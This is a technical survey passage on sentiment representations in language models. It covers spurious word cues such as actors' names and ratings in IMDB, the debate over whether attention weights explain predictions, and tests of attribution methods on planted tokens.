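Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such a representation in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. At each layer, these models represent every token by a vector of activations. The researchers collected the vectors for positive and negative adjectives in simple sentences about a film and used five methods to find a direction that separates the two groups. The methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. (The cosine similarity is the dot product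 of two vectors after scaling both to length one.)

In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, a token's position along this direction is much like a polarity score. Later layers take context into account. Across 27 examples with negation, the negated word's position changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. In "Don't doubt it", for instance, "doubt" starts out negative and becomes positive.

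To test whether the direction affects the output, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of phrases from SST, one positive and one negative. They ran a Pythia model on one phrase but replaced its activations along the sentiment direction with those from the other phrase. This reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases when the direction came from the most effective method, which chooses a direction for its effect on the output. The rate was 12% to 17% for directions from the other four methods and 0.6% for a random direction.

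Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer of a larger Pythia model reduced its accuracy from 100% to 62% on review sentences it had classified correctly. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%. A comma has no sentiment, so the model must have gathered information from nearby words and stored it there. A single score per word cannot describe this process, because the vector at a comma is different in every sentence.

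A single direction also describes sentiment incompletely. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, generated positive and negative accounts of 221 events in several tones and for several audiences. In three newer language models (Llama, Mistral and Gemma), the average difference between the representations of positive and negative accounts had nearly the same direction for new events as for the events used to find it, with cosine similarities of about 0.96. But for an individual pair of texts, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

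Part of the rest depended systematically on tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added the part associated with a given tone to Llama's activations, the tone of its output usually changed as intended, and the sentiment stayed the same in 98.7% of outputs. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects the specific words in each pair, since positive and negative accounts of an event must differ in wording.

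A simple classifier can use these representations without changing the language model. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on Llama's activations detect positive and negative sentiment best from the middle layers, with accuracy up to 14% higher than prompting the model. According to *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), such classifiers on a frozen three-billion-parameter Llama model are competitive with models trained specifically for the task on IMDB and SST-2.

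A classifier built on a pretrained language model doesn't have to learn from the labels that "awful" is negative. Word counts in the labelled corpus should therefore matter most for words whose class association the language model could not have predicted, such as an actor's name.

### Fine-tuning on labelled reviews

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples. There is little direct evidence on whether it produces word weights that follow class association. None of the studies of pretrained models described here compares individual word scores with the counts in IMDB or Yelp across a whole vocabulary, as Wu and colleagues did for small attention models. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers artificially associated a few words with a class.

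In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on Amazon reviews. They filtered the training reviews so that every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. This made both words spurious cues, which are associated with a class but don't express sentiment.

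Their neighbourhood analysis compares a word's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. They gave the model one word at a time, averaged the vectors in its last layer, and found the words with the most similar averages. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing". The neighbours of "book" changed from words like "store" and "library" to words like "perfect" and "remarkable".

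To put a number on this movement, Chew and colleagues used a reference model trained on unfiltered reviews. For each of the word's 100 nearest neighbours, it gives the probability of a positive label, and the score is

spurious score = average of |probability for neighbour i before fine-tuning − probability for neighbour i after it|

On a scale from 0 to 100, "movie" scored 67.4 after fine-tuning on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after fine-tuning on unfiltered ones. "Film", which the researchers had not tied to a class, scored 0.03 in both cases. The two words have almost the same meaning and started close together, so "movie" must have moved because of its own association with the labels.

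The change also affected predictions. The fine-tuned model classified 95.7% of reviews correctly when the artificial association held in the test set too, but only 53.3%, close to guessing, on unfiltered reviews that contained at least one of the two words. A model trained on unfiltered reviews reached 95.6% on the same reviews. "Book" and "movie" also moved towards sentiment words, although less clearly, when only 80% or 90% of the reviews containing them had the associated label.

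Chew and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the two words lose their meaning during fine-tuning. The last layer feeds the classifier, so any word that strongly affects the prediction is likely to end up near other words with the same effect. When the researchers kept the fine-tuned RoBERTa and retrained only its final classifier on unfiltered reviews, accuracy on the difficult test rose from 53.3% to 88.9%. The model's vectors must therefore still have contained much of the information needed to classify these reviews correctly.

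With RoBERTa frozen and only the classifier trained on the filtered reviews, accuracy was 89.5% on reviews where the association held and 77.3% on the difficult test. A model can thus learn a spurious cue even if its word vectors stay fixed, but the drop in accuracy was much larger when training could change them.

A sentiment classifier can learn to rely on an actor's name from few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on about 25,000 excerpts, mostly two sentences long, from IMDB reviews. They inserted one actor's name into positive excerpts and another's into negative ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training texts, inserting the "negative" actor's name into positive test excerpts lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. Inserting the "positive" actor's name into negative test excerpts lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When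 the names appeared in 1% of the training texts, the model misclassified every test excerpt containing the name associated with the opposite sentiment.

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how consistently each name appeared with one class. When each name appeared in 0.1% of the training texts and 80% of those texts belonged to the associated class, the wrong name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. That is about 25 texts per name, 20 in one class and 5 in the other. Such a name has a z-statistic of 3, which is below the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues used to look for spurious words. The effect would probably be smaller in full reviews, because they contain many more words that express sentiment.

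GPT-2 divides the processing of names much as the small attention models do. An early layer adds information to the vectors at the name's position. In the last layers, a few attention heads (components that each compute their own attention weights) attend to the name and shift the output towards its class. The researchers copied only the activations along this route from texts with the "negative" actor into the same texts with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on accuracy for positive excerpts and 69% for negative ones.

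Both experiments used artificially strong associations, and natural ones may have much less influence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched automatically for patterns that are associated with a label but irrelevant to the task, and found none in SST-2 or IMDB that the trained classifiers depended on. The search began with 5,000 training texts per task, and a name that occurs in 0.1% of reviews would appear in only about five of them, so the search could have missed associations as rare as those that affected GPT-2.

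## Whether attention and attribution scores show what a decision rests on

"Awful" can have a high attention score across a corpus and still not affect the prediction for one review, because many other words in that review already indicate the same class. Researchers nevertheless often explain single predictions by highlighting the words with the most attention. They call such an explanation faithful if the highlighted words produced the prediction, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Highlighting "awful" in a negative review is plausible even if the word didn't affect the prediction. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input or the model and checking whether the prediction changes.

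### Changing the weights of a trained model

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text forwards and backwards, with an attention layer on top of its states. On IMDB, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The first was based on the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if the word's input changed slightly. The second, leave-one-out, is the change in the output when the word is deleted.

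Jain and Wallace measured agreement between word rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on just over two-thirds of word pairs, where chance would give half. Most words in a review are neutral and their order is largely arbitrary, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradients and leave-one-out agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

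The agreement between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 when an encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM. Part of this rise is automatic, because the gradient measure in such a model is roughly a word's attention weight multiplied by the size of its polarity score. Both measures therefore include the attention weight.

Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its positions 100 times, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a positive label a probability of 0.01. Shuffling typically changed that probability by 0.006. Predictions for many other texts also changed little, even when one word had started with a very large weight.

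Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that barely overlapped with the originals. In one review, the model could attend to "was" instead of "waste" and make the same prediction. They conclude that highlighting "waste" is misleading, since the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

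When a model is confident, the limit of 0.01 still allows a large change in its output f. If the probability of a positive label falls from 0.998 to 0.988, f falls from 6.2 to 4.4, a drop of more than a quarter.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They used IMDB reviews labeled with one of ten ratings and Yelp reviews labeled with one of five. Their main model applies attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they tested the sentence weights. They set the highest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted rating changed. They then did the same with another sentence chosen at random.

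Removing the sentence with the most attention changed the prediction for 14.4% of IMDB reviews and 10.4% of Yelp reviews, compared with 3.6% and 3.4% when a random sentence was removed. Attention therefore carries information about importance. But in 84.2% of IMDB reviews and 87.7% of Yelp reviews, neither removal changed the predicted rating, even though neighbouring ratings such as 8 and 9 should be easy to confuse.

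Another test removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually did better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight did better still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many texts as those where attention needed fewer.

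With a recurrent encoder and attention over single words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the text to change the classifier's decision. Without an encoder, they needed far fewer removals, and attention was generally at least as good a guide as the gradients.

### Why a recurrent model can ignore where it attends

In a recurrent model, attention selects a state, and each state contains information about many words. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the average cosine similarity between each state in a text and the mean of all its states. This was 0.69 for an LSTM on IMDB and 0.53 on Yelp, compared with 0.08 and 0.14 for vectors with random directions. The more similar the states are, the less their weighted average depends on the attention weights.

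Similarity is probably only part of the explanation, because a cosine of 0.69 still corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The line attractors described earlier suggest another part. Suppose that each direction of a bidirectional network keeps a running total of word pushes, and that a word has the same push in both directions. At any position, the forward state contains the total up to that word and the backward state contains the total from that word to the end. Together they contain the total for the entire review, with the current word counted twice:

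output when attending only to position t = total push of all words + push of word t

In this idealised network, moving attention from "waste" to "was" removes only the extra copy of "waste", and the word still contributes to the prediction through the total. This is an inference, because the experiments that found line attractors used networks without attention. It would explain how a model can depend on "waste" while attending to "was".

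Similarity between hidden states would also help explain why attention often goes to words with no sentiment. On Yelp, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention in the LSTM of Mohankumar and colleagues. They then trained a version with a penalty on similar states, which reduced the average cosine to 0.08 on IMDB and 0.06 on Yelp. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 and 0.2 percentage points, and shuffling the attention weights affected the predictions more than in the original model. Human judges preferred the new model's attention weights as explanations for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews.

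### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace's search could freely choose about 179 weights for each IMDB review, which combine into a single output. Many choices can therefore be expected to give the same output. This does not show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one valid explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

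"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested how much an LSTM classifier needed learned attention weights. On IMDB, its F1 score was 0.902 with learned weights and 0.879 with uniform weights. (F1 combines the share of positive reviews that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) On SST, the scores were 0.831 and 0.822. If a model does almost as well with uniform weights, altering its attention weights is a poor test of whether attention explains its predictions.

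They then trained complete adversarial models to match the original model's predictions on all reviews while attending to different words. This is much harder than finding new weights for one review at a time, but it worked. On IMDB, one adversary reached an F1 score of 0.905. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its attention weights and the original ones was 0.615, where 0 means identical weights and 0.69 means no overlap.

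Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original weights were arbitrary by using them in a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. The table shows this classifier's F1 scores on IMDB with weights from different sources.

| Source of the attention weights | F1 score |
|---|---|
| uniform weights | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.888 |
| the original LSTM | 0.905 |
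| the adversarial LSTM | 0.700 |

The original weights help a model that has no access to the LSTM's states, so they are not arbitrary. This rebuts the strongest reading of Jain and Wallace's title. The result is weaker evidence that the weights identify the important words, because the LSTM processes the whole review before it sets them. For instance, it could attend to positive words only in reviews whose states already indicate a positive label, and the weights themselves would then help reveal the label.

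The adversary's result also supports Jain and Wallace in one respect, by showing that an LSTM can classify reviews as well as the original model even when its attention weights are a poor guide to which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that such models exist, and they find the weak correlations between attention and the other measures convincing.

Later researchers disagreed about the adversarial test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that requiring the adversary to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, severely limits what it can learn. The paper also argues that very different attention weights are hard to interpret without knowing which explanations are plausible for the texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights for question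 answering and for inference between sentences. Adversaries may therefore be easy to find partly because the task is classification.

Whether attention shows what a decision rests on was still an open theoretical question in 2024. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect, and that a component they isolate from attention has a causal role in predictions.

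### Scores across the corpus and weights within a review

A word with a negative attention score can still receive the largest attention weight in a short text, as in Sun and Lu's example "is this progress". With invented scores of −1.5, −1.2 and −0.2 for the three words, "progress" would get 61% of the attention. With the same score in a 183-word review where every other word scores zero, it would get about 0.4%.

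Averaging a word's weight over many texts removes some of the chance variation from text to text. On the SST test set, Sun and Lu found that words associated with a class generally had larger average weights than neutral words.

Distinguishing scores from weights removes part of the conflict, because the two sets of findings can both be correct. The evidence that attention follows class association comes mainly from scores across the corpus, in models that attend directly to embeddings, while the evidence against attention as an explanation comes mainly from weights within single texts, in recurrent models. But the distinction can't settle what the weights in an LSTM mean, because a word's hidden state differs from review to review, so the word has no fixed attention score.

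Even in the one-layer model, neither number alone determines what a word does to a prediction. If a word has attention weight q and polarity score s, removing it and rescaling the other weights lowers the output f by

q (s − f) / (1 − q)

A neutral word with a large attention weight can change the output by diluting the other words' scores, while a positive word has no effect if its polarity score equals the review's attention-weighted average. Suppose a strongly positive word has a polarity score of 10 and receives 4% of the attention in a review with an output of 3. Removing it lowers the output to 2.7 and the probability of a positive label from 95% to 94%. The label stays positive, so the decision does not depend on the word, even though the word has high scores and the model uses it as intended.

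In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) multiplied each attention weight by a learned score for the word, which is the same wherever the word appears in the corpus. They tested the resulting rankings by deleting the top words from IMDB reviews until the prediction changed, and averaged the results over five encoders, including an LSTM and BERT.

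| Ranking | Share of words deleted, ordinary model | Share of words deleted, with corpus-wide score |
|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 38% | 31% |
| attention weight × its gradient | 17% | 7% |

The modified models' F1 scores on IMDB stayed within about two points of the original models' scores. But the table compares different models, and the modified ones may change their predictions more easily. The table therefore more strongly supports the claim that one can build a model whose decisions depend on fewer words than the claim that the corpus-wide score helps to explain an existing model.

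### Planted cues with a known answer

All these tests compare one measure of importance with another, while the words the model uses remain unknown. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created cases in which the answer is known. They invented two tokens that occur nowhere in the corpus, inserted them at random positions in copies of reviews, and labeled each copy according to the inserted token. These copies enlarged the training set by 20%.

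They then checked that the model had learned the cue. On test reviews that all contained it, models trained on the enlarged data were right almost 100% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The first group must therefore have relied on the cue. An attribution method, which scores each word by its importance to the prediction, should rank the planted token highest.

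Bastings and colleagues also planted two harder cues. In one, the token determines the label only if a second special token is present. In the other, the order of two tokens determines it. They compared these methods:

- Gradient length: the length of the gradient of the output with respect to the word's embedding.
- Gradient mean: the average of the entries of that gradient.
- Gradient times input: the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.
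- Integrated gradients: the average gradient on a straight path from an uninformative baseline to the real embedding, multiplied by the difference between the two.
- LIME: the weights of a linear model that predicts the classifier's output for many copies of the text with random words hidden.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top on IMDB. For cues with two tokens, a value of 0.50 could mean that a method always found one of them and missed the other. The rows for integrated gradients and LIME use some of the best settings. Integrated gradients uses a baseline that stands for an unknown or masked word, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies.

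| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: with second token | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: with second token | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
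| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For BERT, gradient length is the best method on both harder cues, followed by LIME. For the LSTM, integrated gradients and LIME are the most reliable overall, and gradient length typically finds only about half of a two-token cue. Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Using a padding token as the baseline reduced the rate at which integrated gradients found the single planted token in BERT from 99% to 28%.

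The one-layer attention model shows why no method is best for every architecture. If attention is uniform over T tokens, the gradient of the output with respect to every embedding is v/T, so gradient length is the same for "awful" and "film" and doesn't distinguish them. Gradient times input gives a word's polarity score divided by T, which is exactly its contribution to the output. In BERT, however, gradient length was far better than gradient times input.

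The choice of attribution method can determine whether a classifier seems to rely on a suspected spurious cue, such as an actor's name. For one SST-2 sentence and a BERT classifier, Bastings and colleagues found that "eastwood" had the highest score of any word by gradient length, the lowest by gradient times input and by LIME, and a middling score by integrated gradients.

The planted cues are an easy case in one respect, because each one fully determines the label. Words such as "best" are only partly associated with a class, and a classifier combines them with many others, so a method that finds a planted token might still rank ordinary sentiment words badly. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once and did not test attention weights.

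Researchers have not settled on one standard test of faithfulness, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the tests they use are not equivalent. Some researchers remove the highest-scoring words and record how far the prediction falls, while others check whether the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and a baseline output. A method can pass the second test by design and still do badly on planted cues, as integrated gradients did with a poor baseline.

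*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of changing 116 features inside a language model. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and integrated gradients had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effects when the classifier was linear, but no significant correlation with their direction. These features were not words, but the result is a reason to check the sign of an attribution separately.

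### Which reading answers which question

| Question | Suitable reading | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which words does a corpus associate with a class? | measures based on word counts | independent of any model |
| Which words does a one-layer attention model generally favour? | polarity score and attention score together | LSTMs and BERT have no fixed scores of this kind |
| Which positions does a recurrent model read from? | attention weights | a position also contains information about other words |
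| Which words produced one prediction? | an attribution method that finds planted cues in the same kind of model | ordinary words are less decisive than planted cues |
| Would the prediction change without a certain word? | a change to the review itself | other words may compensate |

To test a suspected cue such as an actor's name, a researcher could first plant an artificial name in the same corpus and see which method finds it in the model being studied. The artificial name should have as many tokens as the real one, because several methods that always found a single planted token often missed part of a planted pair. The researcher could then use the chosen method to find reviews in which the real name seems to matter, and replace the name in those reviews to test whether it does.

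## Class-associated words that do not express sentiment

The name "Spielberg" occurs more often in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones because reviewers like many of Steven Spielberg's films. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the name as a sign of a positive review, as it does with "wonderful". Most people would call the name's association with the positive class spurious and that of "wonderful" genuine, but researchers disagree about how to define the difference. Gardner and colleagues argue that both associations are spurious in a test of language understanding.

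### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of a text gives any information about its label. With two balanced classes and words as the features, this means that

P(positive | the word occurs) = ½

for every word in the vocabulary. They regard language understanding as a task of this kind, since the meaning of a sentence comes from the way its words combine. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. If a model can get the labels right from single words, its accuracy does not show that it understands how words combine.

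Critics accept that "amazing" occurs mostly in positive reviews, and that a system meant only to sort reviews can usefully rely on this. They object to treating the resulting accuracy as evidence of understanding.

A simple model of biased sampling describes how such associations get into a dataset. Imagine a population of texts in which every word occurs equally often in both classes, and a person who draws texts from it. Whenever a text contains a certain word and has a negative label, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. For every positive text with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain on average, so

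P(positive | the word occurs) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The result is ½ if r is zero and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. In SST-2, "best" appears in 128 sentences, 103 of them positive, so r would be about 0.76. The model only approximates the outcome of people's habits, such as using "amazing" mainly when they are pleased. Gardner and colleagues don't suggest that anyone collects texts the way it describes.

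Their test, the z-statistic described earlier, checks whether r could be zero. Collecting more texts in the same way makes an association easier to detect without removing it. If a word has r = 0.1, 52.6% of its occurrences are in positive texts, and it reaches a threshold of z = 5 after about 9,000 occurrences. In a large enough corpus, almost every common word would therefore count as an artifact.

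Editing existing texts can reduce these associations. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong simplifying assumptions, the practical way to do this is to make edits that change the label about half the time, regardless of which words the text contains. They compared two sets of edited texts from an earlier project. In a set of yes-or-no questions, 43% of edits changed the answer for the median word, and almost all the associations disappeared. The edits to IMDB reviews always changed the label, and the associations in the edited reviews were about as strong as in the originals.

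A footnote in the same paper weakens the claim that every association is an artifact. It discusses the task of deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. After the verb "have", a phrase starting with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. Gardner and colleagues do not count this as an artifact because the rules of English nearly determine the answer. One could argue similarly that "terrific" is far more likely to appear in praise than in complaint because of its meaning.

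### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that researchers use "spurious" in several senses. Some mean an association that exists for no apparent reason, and others mean one that fails in new contexts. The association between "amazing" and positive reviews is not spurious in the first sense, because it has an obvious reason, but it may be spurious in the second, because a model that relies on it will make mistakes with negation and sarcasm.

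They also show that balancing single words does not prevent a model from taking shortcuts. Their example is a training set of four texts:

- "very good" (positive)
- "very bad" (negative)
- "not good" (negative)
- "not bad" (positive)

Each word occurs once in each class, so the set meets the definition of a competency problem. A model can still classify all four texts correctly by memorising the word pairs, but it would then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, then longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, a model has nothing left to learn from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful compromise exists.

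They doubt that perfectly balanced data should be a goal, because readers need default meanings when the context gives little information. For example, people normally assume that someone who receives a gift is happy. By the same reasoning, a model trained on perfectly balanced reviews would have no basis for classifying a review containing only the word "amazing".

### Informative words and words that should not matter

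*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a word can predict the label in a corpus even if changing the word would not change the label, and that changing a word can change the label even if the word does not predict it. If changing a word would never change the label, the label is counterfactually invariant to that word. The term comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), which applies it to models whose predictions stay the same when irrelevant parts of a text change. A correlation between such a word and the label is close to spurious in the usual statistical sense. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a correlation is causal if changing one variable also changes the other, and that most sciences call a non-causal correlation spurious.

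Eisenstein's example is a toy language of restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a food, continues with a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective such as "delicious" or "disappointing". Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. But the reviewers happen to like pizza more than sushi, so the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
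| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

Here α measures the reviewers' preference and is unrelated to the average signed frequency. With α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so "pizza" predicts the label fairly well. But replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any sentence. Eisenstein thinks researchers should remove this kind of association because it could easily reverse among reviewers with different tastes. The association between "amazing" and positive reviews is much less likely to reverse.

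Conversely, a negation can reverse sentiment without being associated with either class. Suppose 90% of positive sentences say the food "was delicious" and 10% say it "wasn't disappointing", while 90% of negative sentences say it "was disappointing" and 10% say it "wasn't delicious". "Wasn't" occurs in 10% of the sentences in each class, so by itself it carries no information about the label, but replacing "was" with "wasn't" reverses a sentence's sentiment. Its average signed frequency is zero, and Wu and colleagues would call it irrelevant.

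In the same example, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. For "delicious" to become uninformative, positive and negative sentences would have to use it equally often. For "wasn't" to stay uninformative too, half of the sentences in each class would need a negation, which is not how people write reviews. A richer language adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects datasets that meet all of them to be extremely rare. Single words therefore become associated with labels even without bias in how people collect the texts.

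Word counts alone cannot show which associations are harmful. Eisenstein concludes that this requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acts in the film. A correlation between a word and a label is spurious in the causal sense only if the two are associated in the corpus and changing the word would not change the label. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) later supported the need for outside knowledge by proving that counterfactual invariance implies certain statistical independences, but that finding those independences in data puts no limit on how badly invariance can fail.

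Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the distinction into two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced the word.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with the other label would produce the word's label.

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" scores high on necessity in many sentences but low on sufficiency, since adding it to a review does not reliably make the review negative. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model should ignore the name but must use "not" together with the words around it. A model needs "not" to classify "not good" correctly, but it should not predict a negative label whenever the word appears.

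Both probabilities depend on the sentence. Joshi and colleagues note that the title "Titanic" usually has no effect on a review's sentiment, but it does when the review puts another film on a similar level to *Titanic*. Likewise, a critic who writes that a director "is no Spielberg" uses the name to express an opinion. A word that is spurious on average can therefore still express sentiment in some sentences, and a list of spurious words will be wrong about those uses.

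### Asking people which words are genuine

A more practical approach is to ask people. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a word's association genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. Two people judged each word in their study and agreed about 96% of the time. Most disagreements came from slang and abbreviations.

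This agreement suggests that the distinction is clear enough to use, at least for words with strong associations, but some cases are debatable. Chew and colleagues give the example of "performances", which a classifier may wrongly associate with positive film reviews. In Amazon reviews of Kindle books, "free" is associated with the negative class, according to *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020). Being free is not a fault in a book, but a reader may mention it to explain why they started a bad one.

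The three approaches give these verdicts on "terrific", "Spielberg" and a written rating of "7/10", if all three are associated with the positive class:

| Test | "terrific" | "Spielberg" | "7/10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it predict the label by itself? | yes, so spurious | yes, so spurious | yes, so spurious |
| Would changing it change the label? | often, so not spurious | rarely, so spurious | usually, so not spurious |
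| Would people expect it to decide the label? | yes, so genuine | no, so spurious | yes, so genuine |

Everyone agrees that "Spielberg" is a spurious feature, but "terrific" is spurious only under the definition of a competency problem. That definition seems too strict for sentiment classification, where recognising praise is part of the classifier's task.

A rating in the review text, such as "7/10", is harder to judge because IMDB labels are themselves based on scores. Reviewers enter a number on the website, and Maas and colleagues labelled reviews with 7 or more as positive. Changing "7/10" to "3/10" in the text would not alter that number, but neither would deleting "terrific". It is more useful to ask what a reader would conclude from the changed text, or what the reviewer would have written with a different opinion. By either test, "7/10" expresses sentiment, as "terrific" does and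 "Spielberg" does not.

A model can classify a review from a rating such as "7/10" without using the rest of the text. A correct answer then shows only that the model can use a number, which is the kind of problem that concerns Gardner and colleagues. For this reason, researchers who audit IMDB generally describe ratings as a shortcut. Whether ratings should remain in the texts depends on the classifier's purpose. They are excellent evidence for sorting reviews, but they make the corpus a poorer test of language understanding.

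### Finding spurious words by matching sentences

Wang and Culotta also tried to predict the human judgements automatically. Their corpus, which they call IMDB, contains 10,662 single sentences from film reviews and is different from the collection of 50,000 full reviews.

They trained a bag-of-words logistic regression on the sentences and kept the 366 words with weights above 1.0 or below −1.0. A weight of 1 multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 2.7 each time the word occurs. They report human judgements for 264 words, with 174 judged genuine and 90, about a third, judged spurious. The spurious words included "spielberg" on the positive side and "seagal" (for the actor Steven Seagal) on the negative side, where it had a larger weight than "failure".

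Each sentence containing one of the selected words was compared with sentences that lack the word, to find one in which a different word appears in a similar context. Similarity was measured using BERT vectors for the five words on either side. One positive sentence describes a film "under the direction of spielberg", and its match, also positive, has "kevin" in the same place. In another pair, the sentence with "refreshing" is positive and its match with "rare" is negative.

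With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word is

effect = average of (label of the sentence − label of its match)

If the matches were random sentences from a balanced corpus, their labels would average zero, and the effect would equal the word's posterior difference. So the method adds information only to the extent that the matched contexts are alike. Ten surrounding words often leave out the part of a sentence that determines its sentiment. Wang and Culotta found that some genuine and spurious words had very similar estimated effects but differed in the quality of their matches.

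They therefore trained a second classifier to judge whether a word was spurious, using features such as the estimated effect, the similarity of the matches and the word's original weight. Given one spurious and one genuine word, it rated the spurious word more likely to be spurious 77.6% of the time for film sentences and 65.7% of the time for Kindle reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the Kindle words and applied to the film words reached 74.1%, so what it learned applied to both kinds of review.

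The method is good enough to produce a list for people to check, but not to replace their judgement. Many errors involved words that occurred too rarely for the method to find close matches. Names are especially likely to be rare, so there is the least evidence about some of the words it should find.

### Ratings, names and running times in IMDB

Single words are the wrong unit for finding a rating such as "7/10", because "10" also occurs in "1/10". Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched for phrases instead. Their method has four steps:

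1. Train a grammar on the sentences of the reviews without showing it the labels. The grammar has 96 categories, and each category learns to produce phrases that play a similar role.
2. Find the most likely grammatical tree for each sentence, and collect all the phrases that form a complete branch of a tree.
3. Compute the mutual information between each phrase and the label, which is the average amount that knowing whether the phrase occurs tells us about the class.
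4. Group the highest-ranking phrases by their category and by the class in which they mostly occur.

Most of the top phrases were ordinary expressions of sentiment, but some categories contained other patterns. For each group, the table shows how many training reviews contain at least one of its phrases.

| Group | Examples | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ratings | "4/10", "1/10" | 416 | 13 |
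| High ratings | "10/10", "7/10" | 5 | 481 |
| Names, mostly negative | "steven seagal", "uwe boll" | 167 | 7 |
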